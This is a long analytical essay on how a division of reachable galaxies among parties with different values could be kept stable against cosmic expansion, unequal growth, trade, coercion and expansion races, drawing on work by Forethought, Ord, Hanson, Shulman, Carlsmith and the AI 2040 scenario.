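# Keeping a division of cosmic resources between value systems stable

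## What a division between value systems is and how it can fail

A division of cosmic resources is an arrangement in which groups with different aims each take part of the matter and energy in space and use it as they choose. The idea comes from a small literature, mostly by philosophers and AI researchers, on what a civilisation able to settle other stars should do with them. The two main alternatives are that everyone comes to share the same aims, or that one group wins control and imposes its own. A division leaves several powers with different aims side by side, so it is worth little unless it lasts, possibly for billions of years.

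A value system is a set of aims for the use of resources, such as creating as many happy lives as possible or worshipping a particular god. A party is a group, institution or AI that holds resources on behalf of a value system. A settlement is an agreement that gives each party a stated share of the resources. Defection means breaking the settlement by taking, destroying or threatening things in ways it does not allow.

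In a simple example, three parties divide cosmic resources. Party A wants ordinary human life near Earth and holds 20 per cent. Party B wants as many happy lives as possible and holds 40 per cent. Party C wants expansion for its own sake and also holds 40 per cent. The division is still working at a later date if each party has roughly its agreed share and can use it as it wishes. It has failed if a party has lost half its galaxies, or has kept them all but runs them on a neighbour's orders. This test leaves out whether the parties use their shares well, because they would never agree on that.

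### Why divide at all

A value system can benefit from a lasting share of resources even if no one else ever adopts its values. This matters if agreement is unlikely, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought think it is. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they point out that people now agree on goods like health and wealth largely because these help with almost any aim. That agreement should weaken once technology lets people pursue very specific ends. Two people who both became utilitarians could still disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

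So they put more hope in trade. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense moral views, while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group then gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards, because one galaxy is ample for the majority and the utilitarians lose almost nothing by giving it up.

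The 2025 essay *Stratified Utopia* illustrates the same intuition with numbers. It contrasts "mundane" values, which concern things near Earth and are soon satisfied, with "exotic" values, which always favour more resources, wherever they are. If each side values all of its favourite region at 100 and all of the other region at 1, splitting both regions evenly gives each side 50.5, while letting each side have its favourite region gives each 100. Two standard solutions from bargaining theory both select the second division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

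Party A fits this description very well. About 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so its 20 per cent share is about 4 billion, and it needs only one. It can trade nearly all of them for guarantees about the one it cares about.

A division between B and C is harder. Both want as many galaxies as possible and neither minds which ones, so neither can offer the other something it values less than the other does. Forethought expects little gain from trade between views of this kind, where twice the resources means twice the value and the far future counts as much as the present. A shared project might still bring some gain. If C cares only that the frontier keeps moving, B could fill the settled galaxies with happy people. Otherwise, B benefits from the division mainly by avoiding the losses of a fight. To a party with linear aims, a certain 40 per cent is worth the same as a 40 per cent chance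 of everything. If B's share were 40 per cent and it came to believe that it had a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, fighting would look better than the settlement unless it destroyed more than a third of the prize. The Milky Way example is therefore the easiest case of a division, and most of the strain in the three-party case is between B and C.

### How likely a lasting division is

*Stratified Utopia* is one of the few works on this subject to give probabilities. Its argument needs four premises, and a note gives a rough probability for each: that resources go to whichever values they matter to most (75 per cent), that mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens (50 per cent), that they still favour different resources at that point (45 per cent), and that the allocation persists (30 per cent). Multiplying these gives a probability of about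 5 per cent that all four hold.

The essay calls the multiplication naive, and the inputs are judgements that don't come from a model. Persistence gets the lowest of the four estimates, at 30 per cent. The other three multiply to about 17 per cent, so on these numbers the division comes about in roughly one case in six and lasts in 30 per cent of those. The essay suggests that a division might last because of binding long-term contracts, especially ones backed by an AI that can make credible commitments, or because territory may be easier to defend than to take. It might fail because agreements made today may not bind anyone in the far future, or because attack may turn out to be easier than defence. The 30 per cent also covers allocations that arise by any route, including war and autocracy. A settlement designed to last might do better, though the essay doesn't show how much better.

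In the comments, a reader raised a more basic objection: some people see each other's ideal worlds as harmful. One person sees wild nature as full of suffering, and another sees life in an environment managed entirely by AI as a kind of torture. Giving each a territory satisfies neither, because each still objects to what happens in the other's. The author replied that this is an empirical matter. People who worry about suffering in nature tend to care about scale, so they would care far more about the distant galaxies than about Earth. The author had no good answer for a value system that wants only the absence of suffering on Earth, but thought such cases were rare and contested holy sites were a more common problem. The reader was not persuaded, because people with both views do exist and one side would have to lose.

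The reply seems right for mild cases and wrong for severe ones. In a simpler case without A, B and C each hold half of everything. If a galaxy held by C does B less harm than a galaxy held by B does it good, B is still better off than in an empty universe. If the harm is greater than the good, and the same is true for C, both would rather see everything destroyed than keep the settlement. No border would fix this, so they would also have to agree not to use their resources for whatever the other finds worst. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about total value, that if some groups produce bad things and there is no limit to how bad things can get, a divided future could be anything from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

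### What distance does to a settlement

Nothing travels faster than light. Light takes about 4 years to reach the nearest star after the Sun, roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. If C breaks the settlement in Andromeda, A won't find out on Earth for about 2.5 million years, and any force A sends will take at least that long to get there.

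The expansion of space adds a harder limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth today can ever reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Figures in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events* (2013) imply a radius of 16.7 billion. This leaves at most about 20 billion galaxies within reach, under 5 per cent of those in the observable universe, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much matter, and other civilisations may have claimed some of it first.

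Gravity holds some galaxies together against the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way is one of 55 galaxies, including Andromeda, that make up the Local Group and will stay together. Everything outside the group is moving away, and in about 150 billion years even the neighbouring groups will be out of reach. They will then be in causal isolation from the Local Group, which means they will be so far away that cosmic expansion stops anything sent from one group from reaching the other.

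The 150 billion years apply to near neighbours. Groups further apart lose touch sooner, and we can estimate roughly when from Ord's figures. Light leaving now can travel another 16.5 billion light-years, measured on a map that stretches along with space. Dividing that by twice the distance between two holdings on the same map gives the number of times they can still exchange a message and a reply.

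| Distance between the holdings today | Exchanges left | Last date for sending anything across |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light-years (Milky Way to Andromeda) | no limit from expansion | none |
| 50 million light-years (Milky Way to the Virgo cluster) | about 165 | about 100 billion years from now |
| 1 billion light-years | about 8 | about 50 billion years from now |
| 8.2 billion light-years | 1 | about 12 billion years from now |

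A settlement between distant galaxy groups needs enforcement only until cosmic expansion isolates them, which will take a very long but finite time. After that, the groups can't attack each other, but they also can't inspect each other or send help. Neighbours within a group remain within reach of each other. Stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, the smallest will burn for trillions, and Ord argues that most of the lives that could ever be lived would fall in the era after isolation. A border within a group therefore has to hold many times longer than a border between groups, with more at stake.

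This is a reason not to draw A's border at the edge of the Milky Way. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by the time the Local Group is alone, and after about 450 billion years the dwarf galaxies around them will have fallen in too. If A held one large galaxy and B the other, their stars would end up mixed together. Giving A the whole Local Group takes 54 more galaxies out of 20 billion from the other parties, and it puts A's border where expansion will eventually make it impossible to cross. B and C could also take only whole groups, so that they never share one.

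All these dates assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density, which is now in some doubt. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping nearly 50 million galaxies, fit a changing density better. Rzeczpospolita's *Największa pomyłka Einsteina powróciła* puts the strength of the signal at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists require before announcing a discovery. Data from a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, also suggest a changing density, according to *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (2026). Cosmologists disagree about how to interpret these results. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she is "very convinced" the expansion differs from what theory predicts. George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks it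 more likely that people are misreading the data, according to N1's *Novo otkriće moglo bi promijeniti sve što znamo o svemiru*.

*Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) argues that the data support a departure from the expected expansion history but cannot determine whether dark energy or gravity itself is the cause. The cause hardly matters for a settlement, because isolation depends only on how space expands in the future, which measurements of the past cannot establish. Ord considers what happens if dark energy weakens. If it weakens only a little, expansion keeps accelerating and the picture stays roughly as above. If it weakens enough for the acceleration to stop, the limit on reachable galaxies disappears and distant parties may never become isolated from each other. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe eventually collapses. Since the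 physics is unsettled, a settlement that works only if isolation arrives on schedule is risky.

### Four ways to fail

When the parties sign, almost everything in the sky is still an unclaimed resource, meaning matter that no party yet holds. B and C could respect each other's existing holdings and still race for the rest. Such an expansion race, a competition to reach unclaimed resources first that leaves all who compete worse off, would gain the group almost nothing. By Ord's figures, the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so if all three parties waited a million years they would lose about 0.02 per cent of it. But if B waits that long and C, with equally fast ships, does not, C reaches every galaxy first and B loses nearly everything. Because waiting is safe for a party only if the others also wait, good intentions are a poor safeguard against a race.

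Unequal growth can undo a division even without a race or a broken rule. If B and C start with equal wealth and C's grows a tenth of a percentage point a year faster, C will be twice as rich as B after about 700 years and some twenty thousand times as rich after ten thousand years. Physical limits would eventually stop such growth, but the early centuries may matter most because, as Forethought suggests, groups might divide space roughly in proportion to their power when they begin to settle it. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, and some may have more children for the same reason, so people with those values come to control more resources. This is a selection effect, a shift of resources towards groups whose values make them better at gaining or keeping resources. The values it favours are not necessarily good.

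A division can also fail through force. Whether seizing territory is worthwhile depends largely on defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Coercion is a harder problem because it can work where invasion cannot. Suppose C threatens to create vast numbers of suffering minds unless B hands over a tenth of its galaxies. C can carry out that threat entirely inside its own territory, so B's defences cannot stop it. Forethought notes that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. MacAskill and Moorhouse are also unsure that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be both acceptable to all sides and stable. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and that writers on threats hold back for fear of encouraging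 them, so anyone designing a division has little published work to draw on.

The last danger is change inside a party, or inside whatever enforces the settlement. Ord warns that the values of a civilisation spread over many galaxies may drift until something very different has replaced it. This could also affect the party's neighbours. Party A, for example, sold nearly 4 billion galaxies for little in return because it had no use for them. If its descendants come to want as many human lives as possible, they will think the same contract cheated them. Under the test, the settlement still works if A's people change their minds freely and keep to their share, even though the original value system has lost its holding. But if C manipulated them into changing, A is no longer using its share as it wishes.

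An enforcer's aims can drift too, whether it is an alliance, an AI, or a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A party that drifts threatens its neighbours, but an enforcer strong enough to restrain all three parties could take all three shares. The parties could guard against this by fixing the enforcer's aims permanently, but that is a form of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. If those aims contain a mistake, the parties can no longer correct it.

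## Choosing what to hold fixed when parties grow at different rates

After the parties sign, they will grow at different speeds, trade, learn new physics and change their minds, and the settlement has to hold something fixed throughout. A party's "40 per cent" could mean a list of named galaxies, a percentage of whatever resources turn out to exist, a weight in votes or weapons, or a stock of titles that the holder may sell. These are roughly equivalent on the day of signing, but they diverge once one party gets richer or someone finds more galaxies.

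### What each kind of share does under strain

Suppose the parties fix their shares as lists of named galaxies, with 4 billion for A, 8 billion for B and 8 billion for C. C's economy can then grow faster than B's, and the parties can trade goods, without moving any border or having to measure anyone's wealth. The lists handle discoveries badly, though. If dark energy turns out weaker than expected and another 5 billion galaxies come within reach, no list covers them, and the parties are again racing to claim territory. If C's ships find that another civilisation already holds 5 billion of the galaxies on C's list, C bears the whole loss and has 3 billion left. Theft is easy to see, because either B runs a galaxy on B's list or someone else does. It is harder to see when a party keeps all its galaxies but takes orders from a richer neighbour, because the borders on the map stay the same.

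Fixing each party's percentage of all resources works better when more resources are discovered, but worse in most other cases. The extra 5 billion galaxies would be split without a new negotiation, with 1 billion going to A and 2 billion each to B and C. After the bad discovery, 15 billion galaxies remain, so A is entitled to 3 billion and B and C to 6 billion each. A must therefore give C 1 billion galaxies, and B must give C 2 billion, some of which may be inhabited by then. The parties also need a unit. Counting galaxies treats a dwarf galaxy as equal to Andromeda, and counting mass ignores how much of it anyone can use, which depends on technology.

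The rule also rewards waste unless it refers to the original stock. If C burns half its galaxies for speed, 16 billion remain in all, and 40 per cent of that is 6.4 billion. C has only 4 billion left, so A and B would owe it another 2.4 billion, and it could burn those too. If the percentage covers wealth as well as raw matter, C would keep only 40 per cent of any extra wealth it created and A only 20 per cent, so both would have less reason to invest and more reason to hide what they had. The first sign of trouble would probably be a party refusing inspection or reporting oddly low reserves.

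A settlement can instead fix what the parties are able to do to each other, through votes on a joint council or limits on their forces. This is most closely tied to a party's safety, but unequal growth upsets it fastest. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a guide to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese after ten years, and America could easily crush its rival. In the scenario, the governments respond by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all sides monitor. Trade can also change the balance of power if one party comes to rely on another for the machines that run its defences,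 and a new weapon can make an agreed limit on ships meaningless. A party would notice that the settlement had failed when it won a council vote and nobody carried out the result.

Tradable titles fix only the initial division and the rules of transfer. Parties that grow faster can buy the others out, and a discovery will enrich some holders and ruin others, though they could insure each other against this. Concentrated ownership doesn't count as failure if the sellers agreed to it, but forced or fraudulent sales do, and a forced sale is hard to tell from a voluntary one from millions of light-years away.

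### Who holds the share

Party B is a group of minds acting for a value system. Suppose half of its members come to share C's aims. If the share follows the members, 20 percentage points move from B to C, and C then holds 60 per cent. If the share is tied to B's founding charter, the remaining members keep all 40 per cent and the converts get none of it.

Following the members rewards whichever party makes members fastest, though it seems fairer. If C's supporters are digital and each copies itself once a year, there will be about a thousand times as many of them after ten years. The parties could count all copies of one mind as one member, but C could still design different minds that agree with it. Following the charter avoids counting members but requires someone to interpret the charter. If B's utilitarians split over which experiences are best, both sides will claim to be the real B.

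If party B splits in two, a division of territory suffers little harm, because the halves can each take 20 per cent in place of B's 40. But a split can seriously damage a council. If each party has one vote, B's side goes from one vote in three to two in four, and if each party has a veto, B's side now has two. Weighting votes by the original shares would remove the incentive to split.

Over billions of years, most parties will also design the minds that replace them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) that a party that doesn't care what its successors value can skip the work of making sure. That work may be small. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age, that digital error correction could preserve a complicated set of values indefinitely, and that an operator could reset a system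 whose goals had drifted. A party still has to know what it wants to preserve, and "ordinary human life" is harder to write down than "more territory".

The neighbours mostly need to know that the successor accepts the old obligations. A workable rule would therefore recognise any successor that accepts them, whatever its values, unless another party engineered the change. Under this rule, B's successors could keep B's galaxies even if they lost all interest in happy lives. Those who still held B's original values would need a right to leave with a proportionate share, established before the quarrel began.

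### When a growth gap closes and when it lasts

If B and C start with equal wealth and grow at 1.0 and 1.1 per cent a year, the ratio of C's wealth to B's after *t* years is (1.011/1.010)^*t*. The last column of the table gives the share of its wealth that C would have to give B to make the two equal again, assuming no earlier rebalancing.

| Years at these rates | C's wealth for each unit of B's | Part of its wealth C hands over to restore equality |
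|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.05 per cent |
| 100 | 1.10 | 4.7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 31 per cent |
| 10,000 | about 20,000 | almost 50 per cent |

The outcome in the bottom row will almost certainly never happen, because even B, the slower party, would by then have an economy 10⁴³ times its original size. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated the physical limits to growth in 2021. If the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of the present one. At 1 per cent a year, the economy would reach that size after about 16,000 years.

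Energy is likely to run short much sooner than atoms. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. If B and C each start with humanity's current energy use and a star like the Sun, and their energy use rises in proportion to their wealth, C will be using all the light of its star after about 2,800 years, when it is sixteen times as rich as B. C then has to stop growing, and B catches up some 280 years later. Better technology might let wealth grow faster than energy use for a while, which would change these dates but not remove the limit.

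More stars would help only briefly. At 1 per cent a year, B would need the output of 100 billion suns after about 5,600 years, long before its ships could have crossed the Milky Way. At best, a party's ships spread in every direction at a constant speed, and the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. The volume's growth rate after *t* years is 3/*t* a year, which falls from 1 per cent after 300 years to 0.0003 per cent after a million, and cosmic expansion eventually stops the growth altogether.

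A gap in growth rates closes by itself if each party has its own bounded territory, keeps it while it is behind, and can learn the techniques the leader has discovered. Equal territories then eventually support roughly equal economies. The lead becomes permanent if, before B catches up, C uses it to gain something that only one party can hold. C could reach unclaimed galaxies first, buy B's titles, rewrite the voting rules or build a force that B cannot resist. B might also expect this and attack while it still had a chance. In the one-star example, C's lead lasts about 3,000 years and peaks at sixteen to one, and B has to rely on C's restraint throughout.

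### What free exchange does to a fixed pattern

Trade would change the shares even if every party grew at the same rate. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the standard argument for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a society where money is distributed in a way that seems fair. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star of the time, then signs a contract that pays him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. A million people willingly pay to come in one season, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. To restore the original pattern, someone would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick concluded that the new distribution is just if the old one was, and that enforcing any pattern requires constant interference in people's lives.

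A is in the same position as the fans in Nozick's Chamberlain example. It has nearly 4 billion galaxies it doesn't need, and C would pay for them. If A sells them all to C, C's share rises from 40 to almost 60 per cent. Both are content with the deal, but it puts B in danger. In 1977 the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to Nozick that the fans' quarters give Chamberlain power over people who never bought a ticket and were never consulted, including people not yet born. Cohen's objection matters more here than in basketball, because what C buys from A might help it conquer B.

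The settlement could limit sales. A complete ban would give up the easiest gain from trade in the arrangement. A narrower rule would let A sell, but only in equal amounts to B and C, so that each ended up with about half. A would get a lower price, since B and C could no longer bid against each other for the larger part. The parties would also have to watch for disguised sales, such as billion-year leases.

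They could instead rebalance from time to time. If C pays B every year, it gives up 0.05 per cent of its wealth and hardly notices. If they wait a thousand years, C owes 31 per cent and may prefer to fight. Frequent payments are therefore much safer, but they require the parties to live close together. Between the Milky Way and Andromeda, it would take 5 million years to request the accounts and receive a reply. Another drawback, shared by any division based on percentages of wealth, is that C keeps only part of what it earns.

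An inalienable minimum protects part of a party's holdings rather than the overall pattern of division. A could own the Local Group on terms that forbid anyone to sell, lease or borrow against it, and trade everything else. A would lose almost nothing under these terms. They would also give some protection against extortion, because C gains little by demanding galaxies that B or A has no power to transfer, though C could demand obedience instead. For B no particular minimum stands out, since B values every galaxy as much as the last. An inalienable minimum also binds descendants who may have good reasons to sell.

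### The dispute over owning galaxies

In 2026 *AI 2040* added a concrete proposal to this argument, although its main text says little about space. *Introducing Plan A* explains that the team moved the details, including the type of auction that would allocate galaxies, to an epilogue and a supplement for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources and may sell them for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before advanced AI can end up permanently owning most galaxies. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell. It also tentatively suggests distributing 10 per cent of resources at once, another 10 per cent after a century and another 10 per cent after a millennium.

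Critics who liked the rest of the scenario objected to making the division permanent. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and a mind that runs on energy can live longer with more of it. In their view, the poor of this future would be condemned to die a thousand times sooner because of who owned what in one particular decade. They also feared that people who expect ownership to be locked in when advanced AI arrives will grab what they can first and fight any safety measure that delays them. They compared the design to post-Soviet Russia, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade.

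The argument about lifespans is strong for anyone whose benefit keeps rising in proportion to resources, as B's does, and weak for A's members, who want ordinary lives. The fear of a scramble applies whatever people want, because anyone who expects current power to fix their share permanently has a reason to gather power now.

The critics suggested two remedies. One was to make each person's allocation unsellable, at least for the resources that determine how long they live. The other was to allocate only the space within 1,000 light-years at first, and to leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later contest or civic process. Waiting lets people correct mistakes between rounds. But ships near the speed of light would cross a shell in about a thousand years. By the hundredth shell, settlers on opposite sides would be 200,000 light-years apart, and the frontier would have moved on long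 before they could vote together, so people would have to decide how to allocate each shell well before ships reached it.

Delay doesn't remove the advantage of faster growth either. If the parties auction the later portions, and B and C bid in proportion to their wealth, C's extra tenth of a percentage point of annual growth gets it 52 per cent of what the two of them buy after a century and 73 per cent after a millennium. Equal claims in every round would prevent this, but someone would have to count the claimants, and the problem of copying would return.

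In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors said the epilogue was an attempt to sketch possible solutions in concrete detail. The author thought that in practice people should mostly leave such questions to AIs, if the AIs were philosophically competent enough, and that making them so might be very difficult.

Other writers think the dispute is premature. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are unlikely to survive the arrival of superintelligence, so it shows a failure of imagination to suppose that company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. A reply under it defended lasting property as one possibility among many, since companies might build AI that follows its specification in the spirit they intended, as current systems roughly do, and such an AI need not redistribute anything. *Dos Capital* also doubts that anyone would respect property at the scale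 of galaxies, and adds that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. In the terms used here, the AIs would be a fourth party growing faster than any of the signatories.

These doubts apply to every kind of share, since someone has to enforce a list of galaxies just as they would a title. According to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the supplement itself suggests that enforcement might require an AI guard on every probe. But titles that people can buy have an extra weakness, because a low sale price makes them less secure. Everything people own today is worth very roughly $500 trillion. If all 20 billion reachable galaxies together sold for that much, each would cost $25,000, and the real price could be far lower. A government a thousand years later might decide that such low prices made the auction unfair and cancel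 it.

### Whether competition favours expansionist values

Selection effects could slowly shift resources towards values like C's. Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) describes how this could happen among minds that run on computers. They could copy themselves quickly, and those that spent their earnings on leisure, art or friendship would leave fewer copies than those that only worked. In the bleakest version, even consciousness disappears because it brings no economic advantage, leaving a rich, technologically advanced economy with nobody to benefit from it. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes.

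Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between several powers, or a strong advantage for defenders that lets each territory ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, it is at least as likely as all three failing to appear. For example, if each had a 50 per cent chance of appearing given that the earlier ones had not, the probability of an evolutionary future would be at least 12.5 per cent.

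Recent history may make that seem too high, because many wasteful customs and institutions have survived for centuries. Assadi discounts this evidence because people today are far richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes too fast for any single way of life to drive out the others. Both conditions could end once growth reaches physical limits. The ceiling that lets B catch up with C would then also bring back an older pressure inside each party, as populations grew until their members had little to spare.

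The Grabby Values Selection Thesis holds that some values lead their holders to expand more than others, so the civilisations that end up with the most space will tend to have those values. It also holds that this selection is likely to be much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. A perfect border would therefore protect B from C, but not from selection among B's own colonies. Those colonies will differ slightly, and the ones that put a little more into founding new colonies and a little less into happy lives will leave more descendants. After enough generations, B could still hold its 40 per cent but behave like C.

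It is less clear how bad the result would be. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* argues that human values came out of harsh competition for limited resources, so competition doesn't have to eliminate everything people care about. Carlsmith leaves open whether any sufficiently intelligent agent would be conscious. If so, a world of pure expanders would contain at least some experience, but he still thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad. B would want better evidence before letting its colonies compete freely.

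### Copying the expansionist

The main reply to all this is that patient parties can behave like expansionists for as long as that benefits them, then follow their own aims. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, developed this reply with two imaginary civilisations, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, which closely resemble B and C. The Eudaimonians want people to lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land, but the Eudaimonians also instruct theirs to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to go.

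A probe already has to carry perhaps exabytes of information, along with fuel, shielding and tools. The extra instruction might add a billionth to the data and slow the journey by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would arrive a hundredth of a light-year behind. In an infinite universe, even that gap would let the Locusts eventually surround them, but the reachable universe is too small for it to matter. Error-correcting codes would protect the instruction from the mutations that drive biological evolution. The Eudaimonians would also have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached, because they could reach no more from there. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so about half of all reachable galaxies are near the end of the journey, where speed is worth least.

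AI researcher Paul Christiano later named the general idea the "strategy-stealing assumption". It holds that a party with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals use, and so has no built-in disadvantage. Robin Hanson, whose model of a race to the frontier inspired Shulman's example, accepted that patient colonists could compete but said doing so would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding it in a human.

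Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail, and distinguishes this problem from wasteful races. If two parties both want to use galaxies for something, each loses by burning them for speed, and they can agree to stop. C would refuse, because it wants to burn galaxies to go faster. Suppose it can turn most of a galaxy into a 1 per cent gain in speed. On a journey of 10 million light-years, it then arrives about 100,000 years before B. B can match C's speed only by burning galaxies it wants to use. If keeping pace used up 30 per cent of every galaxy in B's 40 per cent share, B would have the equivalent of 28 per cent left, while C would have lost nothing it cared about.

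The outcome then depends on how much faster a party can expand by burning resources. Shulman's trillionth is an estimate of the resources needed to carry an instruction, so it is little help in estimating the gain from burning a galaxy. Forethought considers it quite unclear whether anyone could harvest a star fast enough for the waste to be large. After Carlsmith's talk, one reader put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80 per cent, and therefore expected that leaving locusts unchecked would lose around 20 per cent of the value of the future. That estimate is a guess, and it leaves out disasters such as a weapon that destroys space itself.

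Copying can also fail when both sides could lose everything. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* shows this with a small game between B and C. B gets 3 points if it wins, 2 if C wins and 0 if both are ruined. C gets 3 if it wins and 0 otherwise. B moves first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that has a 60 per cent chance of making B win and a 40 per cent chance of ruining both. If B passes, C has the same three options, except that its button has a 60 per cent chance of making C win. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

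C will press, because pressing gives it 1.8 points on average (0.6 × 3) and passing gives it 1.5 (0.5 × 3). B can work out in advance that if it passes, C will press and win 60 per cent of the time. B gets 2 points when C wins, so passing is worth 1.2 to B. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so B surrenders before C has done anything. B lost, even though it had the same button and the same odds and moved first, because it had more to fear from ruin. No strategy it could copy would change that. The theorem behind strategy-stealing assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss, which isn't true here.

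*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds more ordinary disadvantages. Aims that are easy to check are easier to build AIs and institutions for, and simple aims are easier to coordinate around. C can measure its success by counting galaxies, while B has to find out whether billions of minds are happy, and two of its colonies could honestly disagree about the answer. Carlsmith adds that a party may refuse to lie or cause suffering when its rival is willing to, may need to protect fragile human bodies, or may still be thinking after a careless rival has left.

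Carlsmith concedes that the locust example is a bit of a cheat, because out of all possible values it picks the one whose holders want what everyone else hopes to avoid. Nobody knows whether real competition would produce such a party, but a settlement that includes C already has one.

### Shares for A, B and C

A should hold named territory that it cannot sell. It would probably lose any contest that depended on growth, because it wants people to go on living ordinary lives and has to protect them while they do. If votes were proportional to wealth, A's vote would count for almost nothing within a few thousand years. The Local Group gives A all it needs, so A can keep that as its unsellable minimum and sell its other titles in equal parts to B and C. It should spend some of the proceeds on keeping a fixed vote, because it is the party most likely to need one.

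For B and C, percentages are useful mainly for drawing up the lists. They can divide whole galaxy groups equally, agree to split any later discoveries in the same proportions, and refuse all compensation for resources that a party has burned. Neither then has to audit the other's wealth across millions of light-years. The dangerous period is the first few thousand years, when growth can still be exponential and a small difference in rates can compound into a large lead. Rebalancing is practical during that period because the parties still live in one solar system, where a message takes hours. C would give up little by making small yearly transfers to B, and these could end once the parties had dispersed to their own territories.

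B could keep up with C by copying it if it had to, but this could take a trillionth of B's resources or a third of them. Lists that the parties respect would save B those resources, because C would gain nothing by arriving first. B would still have to keep its own colonies from becoming expanders. It could give each colony a fixed territory too, so that founding more colonies brought no extra influence within B.

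Fixed lists suit C worst, because C aims to expand and a list is finite. While C still has empty galaxies to fill, keeping the settlement gives it what it wants, and a war might end that. Once it has filled them, it can expand only into B's territory. Giving C the outermost part of the reachable universe would delay that point, since the most distant galaxies will take billions of years to reach, if a moving frontier is enough to satisfy C. The point comes much earlier where C's holdings border B's. Galaxies 50 million light-years apart remain within reach of each other for about 100 billion years, and C could fill its side of such a border within the first billion.

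## Settling who gets unclaimed resources before anyone leaves

Assigning galaxies to B does little for B if C's ships get there first. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes three ways to allocate star systems: finders keepers, an auction, or some principled procedure. If settled systems are easy to defend, the initial division could last indefinitely, apart from later trades and gifts. The parties therefore need a rule for unclaimed resources before the first ship leaves, and the rule has to work even if a party leaves early anyway.

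### How a race selects for speed

The best-known argument for such a rule comes from the model behind Shulman's Locusts. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, a small package of machinery and information, lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which turns local resources into more seeds and launches them at oases further out. Breakdowns and collisions destroy many seeds on the way. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to the first seed that lands there.

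Each colony chooses how long to grow before launching, how far to send its seeds, and how fast and how tough to make them. The number of seeds it can expect to deliver is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources it has built up, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. Suppose a colony at the front can afford 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives the trip. It founds two new colonies, so *G* is 2. A rival lineage could launch sooner, when it could afford only 500 seeds. One would survive, and the rival would gain a little ground in every generation. Eventually only lineages that have used up all such slack remain at the front. There *G* equals 1, so each colony's growth goes into seeds of which, on average, a single one survives.

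The same pressure favors tougher seeds. If a seed faces the same risk of destruction in every light-year, halving that risk reduces *A* to its square root. Hanson calculates that a million seeds that are twice as tough are then worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Colonies that fall behind find more of the oases ahead of them occupied, so they wait longer and try for poorer sites.

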